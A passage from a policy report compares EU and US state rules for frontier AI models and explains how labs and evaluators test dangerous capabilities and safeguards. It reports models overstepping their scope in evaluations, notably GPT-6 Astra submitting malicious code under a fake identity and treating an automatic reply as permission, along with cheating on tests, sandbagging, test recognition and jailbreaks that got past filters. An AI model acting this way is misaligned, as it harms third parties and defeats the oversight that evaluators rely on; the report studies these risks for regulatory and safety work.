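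A developer has to approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a covered model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The framework sets trigger points, such as a stage of development or an amount of training compute, at which the developer runs lighter tests. It also includes an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

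Every developer must examine four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** include making it significantly easier for someone to develop or use such a weapon.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence** covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
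- **Harmful manipulation** covers the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. Suggested examples include major accidents, discrimination and harm to public mental health. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A biased association that makes many hiring tools reject the same applicant would often fall outside the systemic-risk duties, because much weaker models have the same fault. The Act deals with bias in hiring tools mainly through its duties for high-risk systems, which cover data, testing and human oversight and fall chiefly on the company that sells the tool.

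For each risk, the developer describes scenarios in which harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how probable and severe the harm would be. The Code accepts estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate". This flexibility is understandable, since it may be impossible to give an honest probability for a rare catastrophe, but it makes developers' estimates hard to compare.

The developer then compares the results with risk tiers it defined itself. Each tier must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and for each of the four specified risks, at least one tier must be beyond what the model can do. For example, a developer might start a tier at the point where a model can guide an untrained person through a laboratory step that normally requires a specialist. The framework outlines the safeguards each tier requires. When judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable,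 the developer must leave a safety margin, because tests may understate what the model can do and users may get around the safeguards.

### The rule on not proceeding

Under the Code, a developer may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may also have to restrict or cancel the release, or withdraw a model already on the market.

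This goes further than anything in the three state laws, and it applies to internal use as well as release. Its main weakness is that the developer decides what counts as acceptable and whether its own model meets the standard. Two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the Code, provided each had justified its criteria.

The AI Office can examine that justification in the model report, which it normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples are useful because an official who reads them may notice that a model failed a test due to a software bug or a refusal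 rather than a lack of ability. The report also outlines how the developer plans to develop the model over the following six months.

A developer generally has to update the report for its most capable models every six months. It must do so sooner if an incident, a new tool or further training undermines the case for accepting the risks. The AI Office may accept a report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and immediately supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

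The Code leaves the choice of safeguards fairly open. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring requests, training the model to refuse, and giving access to vetted users first. The safeguards a developer chooses must hold up well enough against people who try to defeat them. The security commitment is similarly based on the kinds of attacker the developer must keep away from the model's weights.

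The Code also suggests making at least one senior executive responsible for monitoring systemic risk and barring that person from running research or product development. This seems sensible, since someone in the company has to be in a position to object, and an executive with a launch date to meet has a reason to find the risk acceptable.

### What the state laws require

Each state requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and internal use.

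The laws do not specify what counts as an adequate answer. California's version requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, and according to the Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. New York's wording is slightly stronger, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one. A company with high thresholds and weak mitigations could comply with either law if it described them accurately.

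None of the three laws contains a general ban on releasing a model with unacceptable risks, but they do make a developer's promises enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to withholding models above a certain threshold and it releases one anyway, the state can seek a penalty. But a developer that promises less has less to be penalised for. Developers can also weaken a promise later, as long as they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Whether the laws improve safety therefore depends a good deal on how demanding the frameworks are and whether public criticism deters developers from weakening them.

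The states rely on public disclosure more than the EU does. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California requires developers to publish information that the EU requires them to give to regulators. A large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Researchers and competitors can then compare developers. But developers can redact trade secrets and security-related details, whereas the EU's AI Office generally receives the full model report.

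The states also cover fewer risks. A "catastrophic risk" has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A July 2025 draft had put the first figure at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
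- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight leaves a large gap. If a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in hospital networks and directs the attack itself, a person is in charge throughout, so this probably does not meet the states' definition. The EU's definition of cyber offence covers a model that makes such an attack significantly easier. The EU's list also includes large-scale manipulation, which the states' list omits.

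The state laws are most useful for overseeing internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU Code also applies during development, but it requires a full model report only when the model goes on the market. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own use might therefore tell California about the risks before it told the AI Office. But the state laws set no standard for how thorough the assessments must be, and the summaries are confidential.

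### Evaluators and auditors

The Code requires external evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The developer must give them adequate time, information and access, including access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate time for most tests.

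A developer can skip outside evaluation for a similarly safe or safer model, or if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must treat its own results as less certain. This second exception allows for the shortage of people who can do the work, which was one of Google's objections to outside testing in 2023. A developer that doesn't want an evaluator might search half-heartedly, but it would have to account for the search in its report to the AI Office.

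Testing by outsiders continues after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released versions. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

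The audit establishes whether a developer has met the law's requirements, including compliance with its own framework. It does not establish whether the model is safe, and a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. An external evaluator under the EU Code tests the model but does not audit the company. A legislature that wanted to know both whether the developer complies and whether its model is safe would need to require both an audit and an external evaluation.

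Audit requirements have been hard to get through state legislatures. The July 2025 draft of California's bill would have required audits from 2030, to give a new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York's final text also omits the audit requirements and whistleblower protections found in earlier versions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first in a state AI law.

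Illinois also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the company's response. These protections complement the audit provision because an employee may know about a problem that the developer has kept from its auditor.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

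The EU Code sets the deadline for a first incident report according to the harm. A developer has two days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of the resolution.

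California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Most of these deadlines are shorter in New York and Illinois than in the EU, but the two states define an incident much more narrowly. Suppose a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model and nobody is hurt. Under the EU Code, the developer has five days to report the theft. Under the state laws, theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer would probably not have to report it, even though the thief could now run the model without any safeguards.

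The result is similar if a model acting on its own breaks into another company's network and causes $20 million in damage. That is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but the damage is far below the states' $1 billion threshold. The developer would have to file a state report only if the incident met another part of the definition, for example if the model had deceived the developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

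A report after a theft would give an authority time to warn others before anyone was hurt. The states could require such reports by removing the injury condition for stolen weights, which would add little work for developers unless thefts were common.

### Enforcement and federal law

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules for new models since August 2026, and SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2027 as the date for existing ones. The Act's high-risk duties apply later, from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For more than a year, the EU can act against the developer of a model with systemic risk but cannot enforce the high-risk duties against a company that uses the model to rank job applicants.

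Maximum fines differ widely. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to a $1 million fine. The share is much smaller for the largest developers, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter them more than the fine.

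The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release.

The state laws could make some nonbinding federal guidance enforceable against developers that opt in to it. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent reporting standards, and a developer may then follow it instead of the state's own rules on incident reports. Once a developer declares that it will do so, failing to meet the federal standard violates state law. Illinois lets a federal standard replace its whole Act, but only if the standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

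The table compares the main duties. The EU column combines Article 55 with the Code, which binds only developers who choose to rely on it.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers with the main duties** | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
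| **Safety framework** | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Published; developer must comply with it | Published in detail; developer must comply with it | Published from 2028; developer must comply with it |
| **Release of a new model** | Full model report to the AI Office | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments |
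| **Rule against proceeding with unacceptable risk** | Yes, by the developer's own criteria | Only if the framework contains one | Only if the framework contains one | Only if the framework contains one |
| **Outside scrutiny** | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Developer discloses its use of third parties | Developer discloses its use of third parties | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
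| **Internal use** | Risk assessment throughout development and use | Regular summaries to the state | Regular summaries to the state | Regular summaries to the state |
| **First incident report** | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
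| **Start** | Enforceable from August 2026 for new models, 2027 for existing ones | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |

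## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

The protection offered by a duty to test a model depends on the tests. The seller of a hiring tool can run it on a few thousand past applications, compare the rankings with experts' decisions, and report how often they differ. The developer of a foundation model has no records of past attempts to make a biological weapon with a chatbot and cannot ask anyone to try, so it has to test for the danger indirectly.

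### How an evaluation works

Evaluators begin with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm and what the model would contribute. In one scenario, a person with no laboratory training asks a chatbot for help making a virus. In another, a criminal connects a model to a company's network and leaves it to break in. Evaluators have to measure how much the model helps a person (its uplift) to test the first scenario, and what the model can do alone to test the second.

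Evaluators choose a safe task that requires the same skills as a harmful act, such as growing a harmless virus or breaking into a mock network. The substitute always leaves something out. For example, a beginner who grows a harmless virus in a well-stocked laboratory has not had to obtain the materials or set up the laboratory.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. A chatbot may refuse a question it could answer, so evaluators often switch off its filters or use a version trained without refusals. In some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead counted refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound on the model's score. Evaluators also give the model tools and enough time to work.

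How long a model is allowed to work on a task can change the test result a good deal. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which describes six hacking tasks that take human experts at least eight hours each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so an evaluator who kept the cap would have underestimated the model's ability.

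A score also needs a human baseline. Evaluators measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. To measure what a model can do alone, they can compare its performance with how long experts take on the same tasks. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its main set of hacking exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest.

Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold, usually from its safety framework, and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections in response.

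A threshold defined in words leaves room for judgement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation of the same model, found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This is compatible with OpenAI's conclusion, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. But a developer that wanted to keep its model below the threshold could have emphasised the failures.

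A company testing a hiring tool wants a high score, and it can estimate the tool's usual performance from a sample of ordinary applications. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities instead wants to know the best result a determined user could get, and a high score is a warning. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have failed to draw it out.

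### A trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its known genetic sequence. They describe the study as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. It followed 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

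The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The 77 in the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests and answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

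The main outcome combined three tasks. Participants had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assemble two pieces of DNA with exactly the right sequence, and get cells to produce a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

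In the group with chatbots, 4 of 77 people completed all three tasks (5.2%). In the group without them, 5 of 76 did (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show whether the chatbots helped. If two more people in the chatbot group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with chatbots cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

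Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They assumed that about 19% of people would succeed without chatbots and 40% with them, or roughly 14 and 31 people. Because so few people actually succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If chatbots doubled the odds of success, 9 or 10 people in the chatbot group would be expected to finish, and the researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect that effect only 36% of the time. If chatbots tripled the odds, about 13 would be expected to finish, and the trial would detect the effect 73% of the time.

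The trial provides firmer evidence about the success rate itself. Four successes in 77 would be unlikely if the true rate were much above 13%, so chatbots from mid-2025 did not enable even a fifth of beginners to complete this work in eight weeks. However, five people succeeded with only the internet, so a threat scenario that assumes no beginner could succeed without AI would be wrong.

Chatbots showed some signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 53 of 77 people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. People with chatbots also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing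 how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had chosen in advance.

The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Forty percent of the people with chatbots never uploaded an image to them, and heavier users did no better at growing cells.

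The beginners in the trial were bad at using the models. The trial is still a reasonable measure of uplift among beginners, who would have the same trouble outside the study, but it may understate how much the models could help other people. Someone with more practice might get better answers, and a trained biologist could spot the mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

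The trial also provides limited evidence about later systems, because participants used models from mid-2025 and GPT-5 arrived only in the final weeks. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers already had newer models. Written tests are much faster, and leading models had outscored experts on several of them, but the trial suggests that such scores can overstate how much a model helps a beginner with lab work. Developers therefore have to choose between a quick test that may exaggerate the danger to the public and a slow trial whose results apply to an older model.

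### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking ability is easier to test because the model can carry out the whole task on a computer. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

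Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed the attack on AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. One complete attack is enough to show that a model can do it, whereas the biology trial needed many successes to show that chatbots made a difference.

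AISI's result shows that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. In the test, the model started inside an undefended network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI did not claim that the model could break into a well-defended company.

AISI then built a harder network called "Zero Energy" with the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its three separate sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on each machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, AISI planted no weakness that would let a model in. Building the network took five months, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released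 in 2026 to break it.

AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

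The result has important caveats. A setup mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and there was still no security team to respond. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so the caveats are less reassuring for organisations with old software and few security staff.

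### What a model does without being asked

In these simulations, AISI told the model to attack a target. A model can also cause harm by attacking a target it was not told to attack, as several models did during cyber tests in 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes a test AISI built to study this behaviour safely.

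In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses, which can also harm everyone else who installs it. A hiring company would have little reason to test for anything similar, since its tool scores job applications and cannot open an account on another company's website.

The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios in which the tested model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise with a specified target. In each scenario, earlier attempts had failed, and the model appeared to have internet access by accident. In most scenarios, the model started from a summary of those attempts, which let the researchers imitate a long task without running all of it.

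Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the response to each command, including replies from the people who maintained the outside software. The researchers ran each scenario five times, without the cyber filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. In a typical case, GPT-6 Astra found that the target used a piece of public software and looked up its maintainer. It then wrote malicious code, created a fake identity and submitted a misleading contribution for the maintainer to accept.

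The researchers looked for scenarios likely to produce the behaviour, so the 29% figure doesn't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use. They also expect OpenAI's filters would have blocked much of it. The comparison between models is more useful, since GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without filters. Some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

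Clearer instructions helped a great deal. The researchers took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs with unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. That is still about one run in twelve, which is far too many for a model that may work on thousands of tasks.

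In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The same automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A rule that an AI agent must request approval therefore does little good unless a person reads the request and the agent waits for an answer.

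AISI based the test on past incidents, which makes the scenarios more realistic but limits what the test can find. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that a full assessment also requires spotting new kinds of failure, and that how to do this is still an open question.

### Models that recognise tests

Souly and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that GPT-6 Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. It sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulated websites, such as a faulty test for telling humans from bots. The researchers believe that suspecting a simulation may explain some of the attacks, since a model that thinks nothing is real may take more risks. Yet GPT-6 Astra described a maintainer as a real person in some runs and kept reasoning about harm to ordinary users.

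Evaluators worry that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, which would make the result falsely reassuring. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which is known as sandbagging. Neither problem arises with a simple hiring tool, which gives an application the same score whether or not anyone is testing it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges the problem, and in an update six days after release OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI also reports on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how the model will be graded. Evaluators can look for such passages, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

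More realistic tests should help, and Souly and colleagues tried to make theirs realistic, for instance by letting the simulating model go back and fix its mistakes. But models can work out a lot from small clues. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source AI agent in a closed test environment and trying to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

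### Cheating and tests that are too easy

A test can also give a misleading score when a model finds a shortcut. In a hacking exercise, for example, a model might find the answer in a file that the evaluators left behind by mistake. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

Evaluators then have to decide how to count those runs. Suppose a model solves a task properly in four of ten runs, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% (four of seven) if the evaluators discard the runs with cheating. A developer with a threshold at 50% could conclude from the same ten runs that the model is above the threshold or below it.

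A real attacker would use a shortcut, so it is not obvious that every shortcut should count as a failure. But a shortcut that exists only because of a mistake in the test shows little about the model's ability to attack anything else. Publishing the score under each way of counting would let readers see how much the choice matters, and would take the evaluator almost no extra work.

Many tests have also become too easy. AISI estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025, it calculated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend. Results from METR, a research organisation that makes similar measurements for software work, implied a doubling time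 of about four months.

The latest estimates are the least certain. Only six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a length. A developer could not use such a test to show that its next model was below a threshold, or to tell how far above one it was.

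Longer tasks would fix this for a while, but building and timing them takes a lot of work. AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests that a test can take five months to make and then fail to outlast the models it was meant to test.

### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators can check a developer's own tests only if they have enough access to find what the developer missed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access and matches them to the EU Code's standards of "appropriate" access.

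| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Black-box** | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with filters off | Basic facts, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| **2. Grey-box** | Also retrain the model on their own data and see some of its internal calculations | More detail, such as the methods of internal tests and the share of training data with dangerous uses | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
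| **3. White-box** | Examine and change the model's internal calculations | Nearly everything relevant, including full reports of internal tests | Major jumps in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Retraining is particularly useful because it can reveal an ability that the model does not show under ordinary requests. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model, so an evaluator who only sends requests to an open-weight model is testing a weaker threat than the real one.

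Souly and colleagues could read all of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and run the model without cyber filters. Charnock and colleagues would still class this as black-box access. This access was enough to show that the model would attack outside targets in a simulation. It would give much weaker support to a claim that a model lacks some ability, because the evaluators might have missed that ability. Deeper access therefore matters most when a developer wants to conclude that its model is safe.

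In practice, evaluators often get less time than they need. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the EU Code. In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They may also get too little information. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is less useful than seeing those results.

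Developers have some good reasons for caution. An evaluator who sees the probability a model assigns to each possible word may be able to work out details of the model's design. A leaked list of ways past the filters would help criminals. Staff also have to supervise the evaluators, and a model may change so much during a 20-day test that the developer releases a different version from the one tested.

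Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators could study a model's internal calculations through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's computers, or do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices. Developers could also use temporary accounts and keep records of who viewed what, as is common in other industries. These measures seem reasonable for a few trusted evaluators, but they do not solve the problem of late changes to a model. The second version of Mythos Preview scored higher in AISI's tests, which suggests that evaluators would have to repeat at least some tests on the final version.

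### Models that developers do not submit

Outside testing in the UK is voluntary, so AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI for testing, which the commentary describes as a first for a major model. The commentary does not give Anthropic's reason.

AISI could still test such a model after release, but it might then have access only to the public version. Filters could hide what the model can do, and limits on requests could make it hard to run enough tests. Most importantly, the results would come too late to affect the decision to release. Voluntary testing can therefore leave some models untested before release, when the findings would be most useful, even if every test that is done is rigorous.

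Evaluators can download open-weight models without permission, retrain them and examine their internal calculations, which is more than most developers allow for models they host themselves. AISI tested two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without needing the developers' cooperation. It found that the models' hacking abilities were similar to those of leading closed-weight models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. But unless the developer shares an open-weight model before release, evaluators can begin this testing only when everyone else has the weights too.

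## Tests of safeguards on models served by their developer

If tests show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer can argue that it is safe to release for that reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this argument an "inability safety case". Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop people from misusing it. This second argument works best when the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and so controls the filters.

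### What each safeguard can see

Refusals that the developer trains into a model during tuning add almost nothing to the cost of running it. But the model cannot verify who is using it, and it may fail to refuse kinds of requests that its training did not cover. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

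The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why it helps to limit the number of attempts.

Filters are usually separate, smaller models. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The input filter can miss a request whose danger becomes clear only once the answer begins, and the output filter can miss an answer that looks harmless without the question. A filter limited to one conversation also can't take into account what the same person asked in earlier ones.

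Monitoring across conversations can catch some of the misuse that filters miss. The developer searches past requests for patterns, such as a user who asks about one step of a dangerous process each day. This monitoring can use much more context than a filter, but it often finds misuse only after the model has answered. It may also miss someone who spreads requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

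The developer can then suspend an account or apply stricter rules to it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful purposes) from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Most other users avoid the stricter rules, but this approach depends on flagging the right people, and someone who loses an account can open another.

A developer that hosts its model can repair a weakness for every user at once. OpenAI checks new models against attacks that worked in earlier rounds of testing. But a developer can only repair weaknesses it knows about, and someone has to test the repairs. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to find an attack that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final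 version worked.

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, classifies safeguards against biological misuse but does not recommend a combination of them. According to the taxonomy, researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. The best evidence so far comes from tests of particular systems.

### Anthropic's filters

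Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an input filter and an output filter that Anthropic built around its Claude models. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English for what to allow and block. The rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and blocked advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many examples of allowed and blocked content, and the researchers trained the filters on them. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

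The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that bypass the safeguards for most of the dangerous requests in a field. They reasoned that a beginner trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell good advice from bad, so an occasional answer is of limited use.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

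The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The test may have overstated what the attackers achieved, because some of the highest-scoring answers were long and full of tangential detail. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because of a software error that a test of the output filter alone would have missed. The error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the output.

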